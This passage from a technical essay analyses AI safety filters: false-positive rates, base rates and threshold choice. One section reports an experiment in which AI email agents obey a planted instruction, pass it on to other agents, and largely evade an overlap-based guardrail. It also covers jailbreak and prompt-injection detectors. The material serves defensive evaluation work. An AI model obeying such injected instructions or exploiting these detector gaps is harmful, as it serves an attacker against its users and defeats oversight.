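Suppose a harmless message has probability u of reaching the threshold when the filter compares it with one reference example. It stays below the threshold with probability 1 − u. If the comparisons are independent, it stays below the threshold against all N examples with probability (1 − u)ᴺ, so the filter flags it with probability

1 − (1 − u)ᴺ

When this number is small, it is approximately N × u. For the chat service with 999,900 harmless messages a day and u = 0.00001, the results are:

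| Reference examples | False-positive rate | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9,950 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 95,150 |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 632,000 |

To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1% with 10,000 examples, the operator would need a threshold at which u is about one in ten million.

A flag also becomes weaker evidence as the reference set grows. If recall stays at 80%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 80 with 1,000 references (0.80 / 0.00995) but only 8.4 with 10,000. An operator who converts scores into likelihood ratios should therefore use the best-match scores from the actual reference set, because ratios estimated from single pairs would be far too high. A larger set can still be worthwhile, since recall may improve if the new examples cover material that the old ones missed.

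Face recognition has the same problem when software searches a gallery of stored faces for the person in a photograph. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research showing that as a gallery grows, the scores of wrong matches rise while those of correct matches hardly change. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a lookalike. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) therefore calls a fixed rejection threshold problematic when enrolments keep increasing.

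The independence assumption rarely holds for a safety filter, because reference sets often contain many versions of the same text. Suppose the 10,000 examples are 100 groups of 100 near-copies, and a message that reaches the threshold against one member of a group reaches it against all of them. Then there are only 100 separate chances of a false hit, so the false-positive rate is 0.1% instead of 9.5%. The rate can't exceed N × u, which is 10% here, whatever the correlation.

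Harmless messages also differ in how close they are to harmful material. Suppose 1% of them, such as questions from nurses and security staff, each have a u of 0.001 and the rest have a u of zero. The average is still 0.00001. With 10,000 references, the filter flags almost all of that 1% and none of the rest. The overall rate is much lower than the formula predicts, but the people who send those messages get flagged nearly every time.

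*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note from the US standards institute NIST, extends the formula to references with unequal values of u. The probability of no false hit is then the product (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)... over all the references. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, tested this model on photographs of about 13,000 people. False matches between two women were almost four times as common as between two men, and false matches between a woman and a man were about a tenth as common as those between people of the same sex. The model somewhat overestimated the share of searches with a false hit, as it would if hits were correlated, but it predicted the relative difference between women and men very accurately. When men made up 90% of the gallery, they had the higher rate of false hits, even though two men were less likely to be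 confused than two women.

The composition of a text filter's reference set could matter in the same way. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 references concern medicine and 1,000 concern computing. If u is 0.00001 when a message and a reference share a topic and 0.000001 otherwise, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 8.7% for harmless medical questions and 1.9% for harmless computing questions. With 5,000 references on each topic, both rates would be 5.4%.

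NIST adds that a significant minority of face-search algorithms don't follow the formula. Some adjust the highest scores to keep the false-positive rate constant as the gallery grows. A text filter that also stores harmless examples and classifies text by its nearest neighbours is another exception, since adding harmless examples can lower its false-positive rate.

### What cosine similarity measures

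These calculations assume that the score measures resemblance reliably. For embeddings, whether it does depends on how the model was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their two vectors. They found that under one common training method, the cosine similarity between items is arbitrary.

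For example, suppose two items have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.80. If we divide the first entry of every item's vector by three and multiply the first entry of every user's vector by three, all the predictions stay the same. But the items are now at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their similarity is zero. This way of training does not favor either version. A second way produces only one set of similarities, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether those values are the best measure of meaning. They proved their results only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. They suggest training the model on cosine similarity itself as one remedy.

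Many text-embedding models receive this kind of training, and the evidence for them is more favourable. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. In ten models, the vectors varied fairly evenly across many directions, and no other measure beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, a few directions dominated, so even unrelated sentences could look alike. For those nine, the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average. An operator can check a model by calculating the share of total variance in its single most variable dimension. Parupudi counts a model as dominated by a few directions if that share exceeds 1%. Most of the models built for comparing texts stayed within that limit, but E5-Mistral exceeded it despite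 being trained for that purpose.

A sound measure of overall resemblance can still miss the detail that matters. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about Fulbright grants, identical except that one has "may" where the other has "may very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a refusal, a warning and a request can all share most of their words and subject matter.

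### Resemblance and harm

Two records either describe the same person or they don't, regardless of how they are compared. Whether a message is harmful depends on what it does or is for, and comparing it with a stored example can't establish that.

Quotation is the clearest case. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,826 pairs of hateful or false statements and replies that argued against them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. GPT-4, the best of the language models tested, misclassified 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Instructions that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced these errors. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are mainly of historical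 interest. But GPT-4 could at least use the argument in a reply to classify it, which a filter that only measures overlap can't do.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) directly tested the difference between resemblance and harm, using AI agents that email one another. An instruction hidden in one email can spread if an agent obeys it and repeats it in a reply that another agent later reads. DonkeyRail, a public guardrail, tries to detect this by measuring how much a reply overlaps with the emails the agent retrieved. It calculates three overlap measures (BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR), takes the highest value of each across ten retrieved emails, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. Its default threshold is 0.5.

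In the experiment, an agent received a request to acknowledge a meeting, along with a ticket number, nine harmless old emails and one email containing a planted instruction. The instruction told the agent to add seven to the ticket number, write the result on a separate line, and include the whole procedure in its reply. A second agent then received that reply and a new ticket number, and a third agent received the second agent's reply and another new number. Xiao counted the first agent's reply as functional if both later agents calculated the correct new result, which they couldn't do by copying an old answer. This definition didn't use the guardrail's score.

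Xiao ran 72 versions of the instruction on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Luna produced 19 functional replies and Sol produced none. For comparison, each model wrote 192 legitimate replies to requests that called for an ordinary acknowledgement, a quotation, a paraphrase or the reuse of a template.

| | Luna, threshold 0.5 | Luna, recalibrated | Sol, threshold 0.5 | Sol, recalibrated |
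|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional replies flagged | 11 of 19 | 1 of 19 | none occurred | none occurred |
| Legitimate replies flagged | 70 of 192 | 15 of 192 | 98 of 192 | 69 of 192 |

At the default threshold, DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19 functional replies, and one functional reply scored only 0.013. The false alarms came almost entirely from quotation and template reuse that the user had explicitly requested. DonkeyRail flagged no ordinary acknowledgements and only 2 of 48 paraphrases for each model, but it flagged every quotation and template reply that fully completed its task (30 from Luna and 93 from Sol). If the guardrail had blocked every flagged reply, Luna would have completed 90 tasks instead of 122, and Sol 93 instead of 188.

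Xiao then raised the threshold, using a separate set of 192 legitimate replies from each model and allowing at most three false alarms. The new thresholds produced no false alarms on those replies. On replies to new request templates with differently formatted source emails, they flagged 7.8% of Luna's legitimate replies and 35.9% of Sol's, and detection fell to one functional reply in 19. The templates and formats changed together, so it's unclear which caused the failure. In an earlier round that used the same templates for calibration and testing, the recalibrated threshold produced no false alarms but missed all 13 functional replies.

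Luna's likelihood ratio also doesn't seem to rise steadily with the score. The share of functional replies divided by the share of legitimate replies is 0.66 for scores below 0.5, 1.84 for scores between 0.5 and the recalibrated threshold, and 0.67 for scores above it. The top band contains only one functional reply, so the fall could be chance. Even a ratio of 1.84 is very weak evidence.

### Why DonkeyRail had looked accurate

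DonkeyRail had an AUROC of 0.998 on its original test data. In that data, all the replies with one label contained a fixed roleplay phrase and none of the others did, so the test measured how well the score detected copied wording. In the new experiment, none of Luna's replies contained the phrase, including the functional ones. When Xiao compared functional replies with legitimate ones, the AUROC was 0.64, and it was 0.41 in the earlier round. Both the labels and the replies differed from the original test, so the fall from 0.998 can't be attributed to either change alone.

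Xiao also proves that a perfect result on a substitute label guarantees nothing about the behaviour of interest. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the substitute label is positive whenever the score exceeds 0.5. The AUROC for the substitute is 1. Now let the true label agree with the substitute with probability a, whatever the score. A truly positive item falls in the upper half with probability a, and a truly negative item falls in the lower half with probability a. Both happen with probability a², and the positive item then scores higher. The two items fall in the same half with probability 2a(1 − a), and the positive one then scores higher half the time. The AUROC for the true label is therefore

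a² + a(1 − a) = a

which can be anything from 0 to 1. This rules out an automatic guarantee, but a substitute may still work well. If the scores of positive items are distributed in nearly the same way under both labels, and so are those of negative items, the two AUROCs must be close. To find out, a tester needs both labels for the same items, and DonkeyRail's published data don't include them.

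Xiao found a separate error in the published results for all 21 versions of the classifier. The software had estimated the rates at the 0.5 threshold by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points on the ROC curve, instead of counting the items that scored 0.5 or higher. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 versions and recall alone in the other two, but didn't affect the AUROC. The largest reported discrepancy was in a version that makes a single yes-or-no split on BLEU. Its published false-positive rate was 50.0%, but the true count was 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. Such a classifier gives only two different scores, so a value estimated between them needn't match any real threshold. For the version used in the email experiment, the false-positive rate fell only from 2.2% to 1.9%.

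Xiao's final argument is that the text alone doesn't determine whether a disclosure is permitted. Suppose one company allows an assistant to share a contact's details and another forbids it, but the request, the stored emails and the reply are identical. A filter that uses only the text must make the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them whatever its threshold. Xiao built 64 such pairs. A rule that used only the text therefore got 64 of the 128 decisions right, while a rule that also used the policy got all 128 right.

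The experiment tested only one classifier, on synthetic emails with a harmless arithmetic task, and each agent was certain to receive the previous agent's reply. All 19 functional replies came from one model, and the 72 instructions were variations on one procedure. Xiao's 95% interval for recall at the default threshold is 35% to 77%. Half the legitimate tasks involved heavy copying, which is probably more than in ordinary email, so the overall false-positive rates don't apply to real traffic. The finding that high overlap accompanied properly completed work depends less on the share of tasks with heavy copying.

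### Where similarity remains useful

People who misuse an AI system may adapt to its defences, whereas clerical errors don't change when a statistician moves a threshold. Galinkin and Sablotny cite a 2022 analysis of machine-learning defences in which every evaluated defence failed against attacks adapted to it. In a similarity filter, adaptation makes f₁, the distribution of scores for harmful inputs, less stable than f₀, the distribution for harmless ones, since most harmless users have no reason to adapt. An operator can therefore trust a measured false-positive rate more than a measured recall.

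Similarity works best for detecting copies of items that people have already judged. Whether two image files come from the same photograph is a question of fact, much like whether two records describe the same person. If possessing or distributing that photograph is always prohibited, a match is also nearly enough to show that the item is harmful.

Embeddings can extend this to close variants. Galinkin and Sablotny's embedding classifier missed 4.4% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of other prompts on JailbreakHub, a collection from the same source as most of the classifier's training prompts. It missed 81% of jailbreaks on ToxicChat, a different collection. *Reflex-Guard* reports precision above 0.93 for its best embedding classifiers, but finds that harmful requests with innocent-looking framing fall between the harmful and harmless groups.

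For less familiar material, an operator can treat similarity as one field in a comparison vector, like surname in record linkage. Suppose a message's similarity score has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a separate signal, such as the account's history, has a ratio of 20. If the two are independent among harmful messages and among harmless ones, the combined ratio is 200 and the match weights sum to 7.6 (3.3 + 4.3). Scores from two embedding models reading the same message would not be independent, because a nurse's question that scores high on one will often score high on the other. Multiplying their ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

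## How does the base rate change what an alert means?

The similarity score and account history in the last example had a combined likelihood ratio of 200. The base rate on the imagined chat service is one harmful message in 10,000, so a message with that ratio still has only about a 2% chance of being harmful.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item with score s is harmful:

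P(harmful, given s) = P(harmful) × P(s, given harmful) / P(s)

The same formula holds for "harmless", with the same P(s) in the denominator. Dividing one formula by the other cancels P(s) and leaves a simple rule about odds:

odds of harm after seeing the score = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 9,999 before its score is known. The message therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to have an even chance of being harmful. To have a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, it needs a ratio of 9,999/99, or 101. On the logarithmic scale used in record linkage, the message starts at −13.3 and needs a match weight of +13.3 to reach even odds. The linkage example started at about the same point, which is why most of its links were false even though they all had weights above 9.

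Suppose harmful messages become ten times as common, perhaps because a new jailbreak is circulating. The chance that a message with a ratio of 101 is harmful then rises from 1% to 9.2%, although its text and score are the same. The ranking of messages doesn't change either, so the operator could easily miss the increase.

### Alerts on the chat service

For an alert, the likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Here are two possible thresholds for the service's 1,000,000 daily messages, 100 of them harmful:

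| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 90 | 1,200 |
| True alerts per day | 90 | 60 |
| False alerts per day | 9,999 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 10.7% |

At two minutes per alert, reviewers would spend 336 hours a day reading alerts at the lower threshold and 19 hours at the higher one. Halving the false-positive rate at the lower threshold would nearly double precision, while catching all 100 harmful messages would raise it to only 1.0%.

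Precision is also an average over all the alerts. If both thresholds belong to the same detector, 30 harmful messages and about 9,500 harmless ones score between them. An alert in that range has a 0.3% chance of being correct, a third of the lower threshold's average precision.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. At the lower threshold, the filter classifies 99.0% of messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would get 99.99% right.

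An alert with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful, because a second check has to find one harmful message in 112 instead of one in 10,000. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used two stages when it searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for cybersecurity incidents. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents the company already knew about.

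### Axelsson's argument

Computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

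The main example is a small computer installation with a few dozen users, which logs 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. The results depend heavily on the false-positive rate:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 66% |
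| 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | about 2% |

Axelsson treats each block of ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. At the false alarm rate in the last row, that produces about 100 false alarms a day, few enough for someone to investigate. But Axelsson expected a security officer to stop paying attention when only 2% of alarms were real. This is the weakest step in the argument, because no one had run experiments on it in computer security. Axelsson relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

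Axelsson then compared the target of 0.001% with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while a few came close. Axelsson acknowledged that the traffic rates were assumptions, and those detectors are now obsolete, but the arithmetic still applies. For half of the chat service's alerts to be correct at 60% recall, its false-positive rate would have to be 0.006%, or about 60 false alerts a day.

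### Why a balanced test set is misleading

Many researchers test detectors on sets with similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The prior odds in such a set are 1 to 1, so the lower threshold above, with its likelihood ratio of 90, would have a precision of 98.9%, compared with 0.9% on the chat service. An operator can still use a balanced set to estimate recall and the false-positive rate, then combine them with a realistic base rate to estimate precision.

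*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads), does this calculation. At a fixed threshold, one detector's precision was 89.3% when 10% of inputs were attacks, 43.1% when 1% were, and 7.0% when 0.1% were. All three figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 75. With that ratio, precision would be 0.7% at the chat service's base rate.

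Some test sets are even further from ordinary traffic. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), attacks made up 88.2% of the main test mixture, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a precision of 88.2%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best method caught 12.5% of attacks, a likelihood ratio of 12.5. That gives a precision of about 99% in the test mixture and 0.1% on the chat service. The worst method caught 0.9% of attacks, which is below the false-positive rate, so an alert from it made an attack slightly less likely.

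Precision also depends on which harmless examples are in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of cases were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary harmless cases in the test, 0.039 with only difficult ones, and 0.076 with the study's mixture. If 0.1% were attacks, precision with the mixture would fall to 0.004. Correcting for the base rate is therefore not enough if the harmless examples are easier or harder than real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) also warn that even modest false-positive rates are a problem when most inputs are harmless.

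### How common is harmful use?

Published estimates of the base rate vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that about 8% of real-world queries are malicious, citing research on chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. At that base rate, the lower threshold's precision would be 89%. Companies that run large chatbots report much lower rates for the specific harms they have studied.

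OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates for signs of distress:

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls all of these figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It says it has to accept some false positives for its detection system to find a useful share of cases, but it doesn't publish the system's error rates or explain whether it corrected the estimates for them.

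The distinction matters because a simple count of flags includes the detector's mistakes:

share flagged = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Suppose the true rate is 0.01% and the detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 0.059% of messages, almost six times the true rate. If OpenAI's 0.01% figure for psychosis or mania were a simple count, a false-positive rate of 0.008% would account for four-fifths of it. Missed cases lower the count, but by much less, since even a detector that misses half of all cases only halves the count.

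*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ways the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The study found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Haiku also removed conversations with malicious users, so these figures don't measure deliberate misuse.

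Sharma and colleagues checked both stages against known cases or human labels. The first stage kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the Opus grades were within one level of the human grade. This still allows "moderate" to be confused with "severe", which could matter a great deal for a rare category. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones and the model graded 5% of them as severe, those errors alone would raise the severe count by 50%. The study's confidence intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for conversations in which a user's view of reality actually seemed to have been distorted, are narrow because the sample is large, but they don't account for labelling errors.

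The base rate also depends on the subject of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. If a detector had the same recall and false-positive rate on both subjects, an alert would be much more likely to be correct in a conversation about relationships and lifestyle.

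The best recent base rate for biological weapons comes from a review of exchanges by about 50,000 outside contractors, described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model's safeguards. Those 62 amount to about one for every two million exchanges, though a transcript may contain several exchanges. The figure depends on what Claude Sonnet 5 recognised. The rate among the public could also be quite different, because these contractors are an unusual population.

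Counts of enforcement actions are less informative about base rates. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparing its count of police referrals. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026. The reversals amount to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because some wrongly banned users may not appeal and some rightly banned users may.

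### Messages, conversations and accounts

OpenAI's figures for users are three to seven times its figures for messages, so a base rate, like a false-positive rate, is hard to interpret without its unit. Wang and colleagues found that guardrails that examine a whole session generally had low false-positive rates, while token-level ones had fairly high rates. A system may use more than one unit. For example, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess a flagged "account or conversation" in context.

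Suppose 100,000 people use the chat service and each sends ten messages a day. After 100 days, each has sent 1,000 messages. At the higher threshold's false-positive rate of 0.05%, the chance that a harmless user has had at least one false alert is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.39

if errors are independent. Banning every account with an alert would therefore remove 39% of harmless users, even though the filter is right about 99.95% of their messages.

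An operator can reduce this by requiring several alerts before acting on an account. Suppose that the 10,000 harmful messages in this period come from 2,000 people who send five each. The base rate is still 0.01% for messages, but it is 2% for accounts. At 60% recall, the results are:

| Alerts required | Harmless accounts flagged (of 98,000) | Harmful accounts flagged (of 2,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
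| 1 | 38,600 (39%) | 1,990 (99%) | 5% |
| 2 | 8,800 (9%) | 1,890 (94%) | 18% |
| 3 | 1,400 (1.4%) | 1,560 (78%) | 53% |

Requiring three alerts raises precision tenfold but loses about a fifth of the harmful accounts. It works badly against a user who sends a single harmful message among 1,000. That user's account would reach three alerts only about 6% of the time, and only because of false alerts on other messages. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a similar choice for computer networks, where few users are hackers. Acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

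Requiring several alerts before flagging an account helps less if a user's false alerts are correlated. A nurse who asks about fatal doses every week can trigger the same mistake repeatedly, as can anyone who rewords a question and resends it. Suppose 5% of harmless users have a false-positive rate of 1% and the others have none. The average rate is still 0.05%, and only 4,900 harmless accounts ever have a false alert, far fewer than before. But those accounts average ten false alerts each, so almost all of them reach three. The three-alert rule now flags about 4,890 harmless accounts instead of 1,400, and its precision falls from 53% to under 25%. Counting alerts about the same subject as one would help with reworded questions, but less with a nurse whose work covers many dangerous subjects.

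Missed detections can be correlated too. A user who finds a disguise that works will probably use it again. If the filter catches every message from 60% of harmful users and none from the other 40%, its recall per message is still 60%. But only 60% of harmful users ever trigger a true alert, compared with 99% if the misses were independent.

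## How should the thresholds be chosen?

Knowing that a message has a 2% chance of being harmful doesn't tell an operator whether to block it. The main rules for choosing thresholds differ in what they fix and what they leave to vary:

| The operator fixes | Left to vary | Uses the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a wrong block, a miss and a review | Error rates and number of reviews | Yes |
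| The highest acceptable chance of error in each decision | Error rates and number of reviews | Yes |
| The false-positive rate | Recall and precision | No |
| The number of reviews | Both error rates | No |
| Equal weight for recall and specificity | Both error rates and total cost | No |

### The cheapest action

Suppose that blocking a harmless message costs F, missing a harmful one costs H, and a review costs R and always reaches the right answer. Other correct decisions cost nothing. For a message with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are:

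- Pass: p × H
- Block: (1 − p) × F
- Review: R

The operator should pass the message if p is below R/H, because the expected loss from passing it, pH, is then less than the loss from review, R. The operator should block it if p is above 1 − R/F, because the expected loss from blocking it, (1 − p)F, is then less than R. Between these thresholds, review has the lowest expected loss. With F = 20, H = 10,000 and R = 2, the operator passes messages with p below 0.0002, blocks those with p above 0.9 and reviews the rest.

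The review zone disappears if R is more than FH/(F + H), which here is just under 20. The operator would then need only one threshold, F/(F + H), and would block any message with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Reliable review with a low R therefore raises the blocking threshold from 0.2% to 90%.

Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into likelihood ratios. At the chat service's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the review zone runs from a ratio of 2 to about 90,000. If harmful messages became ten times as common, it would run from 0.2 to about 9,000, even if all costs stayed the same.

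In *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968), Tepping applied this reasoning to the subscriber files of two magazine publishers. Staff at one publisher estimated that linking an order to the wrong subscriber cost $6.01 and failing to link it to the right one cost $2.59. They also estimated the costs of three intermediate actions: linking provisionally while looking for more information, rejecting provisionally, and doing nothing until more information arrived. The cheapest policy was to link pairs with a match probability above 92%, link provisionally between 64% and 92%, reject provisionally between 19% and 64%, and reject the rest. Doing nothing was never the cheapest action.

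On a sample of about 192,000 pairs, this policy had an expected cost of about $950, compared with $1,800 for the publisher's existing rule. The saving is probably somewhat overstated, because Tepping chose the actions and measured their cost on the same sample.

*Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching* (Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides, 2001) also minimises expected cost, but expresses the thresholds between actions as likelihood ratios. It repeats Tepping's criticism that Fellegi and Sunter's rule, which minimises reviews within fixed error limits, ignores the difference in cost between a false link and a missed one, the cost of review, and the mistakes reviewers make. Better evidence can save far more than a better threshold. In the paper's simulation of a million comparisons, 10% of them matches, the total cost fell from about $109,000 when the rule used one field to about $3 when it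 used ten.

### When nobody can state the cost of a miss

One objection is that nobody knows H for a rare catastrophe. Tepping conceded that costs were often "extremely difficult" to estimate but thought even rough guesses were very useful. His view is easier to accept for magazine subscriptions than for help with a biological weapon, where reasonable estimates of H could differ by a factor of a thousand.

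When error-free review is available, uncertainty about H affects only how much to review. The upper threshold, 1 − R/F, doesn't depend on H, but the lower threshold, R/H, is inversely proportional to it. If H is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the operator should pass only messages with less than a 0.0002% chance of being harmful. That is a fiftieth of the base rate, so reviewers would have to read nearly every message.

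An operator can also work backwards from a threshold to the cost of a miss that it implies. In the previous section's table of alerts, 30 harmful and about 9,500 harmless messages a day scored between the two thresholds. Reviewing them all would cost about 19,000 units, so an operator who lets them pass is treating a miss as costing less than about 635 units. People who can't put a figure on a catastrophe may still be able to say that 635 is too low.

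Smits (2010) points out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that any threshold is optimal for some ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore makes a judgement about this ratio, even if they don't state it. Smits adds that a rough idea of which error matters more is enough. That may be true for choosing between a few medical cutoffs, but for a filter it can matter whether a miss is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

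### Elections Canada's tolerances

An operator can also skip the costs and decide how likely each decision may be to turn out wrong. Block (2018), in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, describes how Elections Canada reformulated its linkage rule in this way. The agency maintains a register of voters and updates it from other government files. Its rule works as follows:

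- Reject a pair if the probability that it is a match is below the tolerance for missed matches.
- Accept a pair if the probability that it is not a match is below the tolerance for false links.
- Otherwise, defer the decision.

(The printed formula appears to swap the names of the two tolerances.) If the probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule makes this equivalent to the Fellegi–Sunter rule. The advantage is that the numbers have a meaning outside the linkage process, unlike the match-weight thresholds in the agency's earlier software, which staff typically adjusted after looking at samples.

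Elections Canada decided that it couldn't realistically defer decisions, because it lacked the time and resources and would have had to contact voters. Without deferral, a rule can keep only one kind of error within its tolerance and leaves the other uncontrolled. The agency considers a false link worse than a missed match, because a false link corrupts a voter's record and is hard to undo, while a later update often corrects a missed match.

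The cost rule has the same form. It passes a message if the probability that it is harmful is below R/H, and blocks it if the probability that it is harmless is below R/F (10% in the example). Operators who can't agree on costs could set these two tolerances directly. Because the 10% limit applies to each blocked message, at most 10% of blocked messages should turn out to be harmless. The Fellegi–Sunter limit on false positives doesn't cap this share, and in the earlier linkage example it allowed 54% of links to be wrong.

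Accurate probabilities are hard to get. Elections Canada relies on date of birth, which agrees fully for 98.77% of true matches and, for a typical date, about 0.01% of non-matches. Suppose that half of the pairs with similar names and different addresses agree on date of birth. Chance agreement is so rare that each pair that agrees has about a 99.99% chance of being a match. A safety filter rarely has a signal this clear, and because its tolerance is lower, it may have to distinguish a probability of 0.02% from one of 0.2%.

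### Fixing an error rate or a workload

Under a Neyman–Pearson rule, the operator sets a limit on the false-positive rate and chooses the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. This doesn't require estimates of the harm from each type of error or the base rate of unsafe inputs, and it suits operators whose main concern is how often they disrupt legitimate users. The recall they get depends on how well the score separates unsafe inputs from safe ones. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that learn only from safe text and flag unusual activations. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, one detector caught 68% of unsafe examples on one language model and 26% on another.

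An operator can limit both error rates, but a single threshold may not be able to satisfy both limits. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) takes this approach to alarms for robots that are about to fail, limiting both false alarms and failures not caught early. Its rule sets no threshold if none passes both tests. The Fellegi–Sunter rule can always satisfy both limits because it sends the difficult cases to review, however many there are.

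The operator can instead fix the number of reviews and send reviewers the highest-scoring messages until the day's capacity runs out. This makes staffing predictable but works badly during an attack. Suppose reviewers can read 510 messages a day and normally receive 20 harmful and 490 harmless ones. If harmful traffic increases tenfold, the same range of scores contains 200 harmful and 490 harmless messages, or 690 in total. The operator must then raise the lower threshold and let 180 of those messages through unread, even though a message with a given score is now more likely to be harmful.

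### The Youden index

The Youden index is recall minus the false-positive rate. Many medical researchers choose the threshold that maximises it, partly because this seems to require no base rate or judgement of how bad each error is. Smits shows that maximising the index nevertheless treats one miss as being as bad as (1 − P)/P false alarms, where P is the share of people who have the disease. That ratio is 3 at a prevalence of 25% and one third at 75%, although a doctor's view of the two errors would hardly change so much between populations.

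At the chat service's base rate, the index gives one miss the same weight as 9,999 false alarms. The index is 0.89 for the previous section's lower threshold and 0.60 for the higher one, so choosing by the index means choosing the lower threshold, which produces 9,999 false alerts a day. The choice would be the same even if a miss were only as bad as 100 false alarms, although the total harm from misses and false alarms would then be more than twice as great as with the higher threshold.

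If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the index peaks where the ratio is 1. A message just above that threshold is barely more likely to be harmful than the average message. Maximising accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as Rzepka and colleagues did, gives the same threshold. Smits accepts the index for medical screening of a rare disease if a positive result only leads to a doctor's visit. By the same reasoning, the index could suit a lightweight first scan but not automatic blocking.

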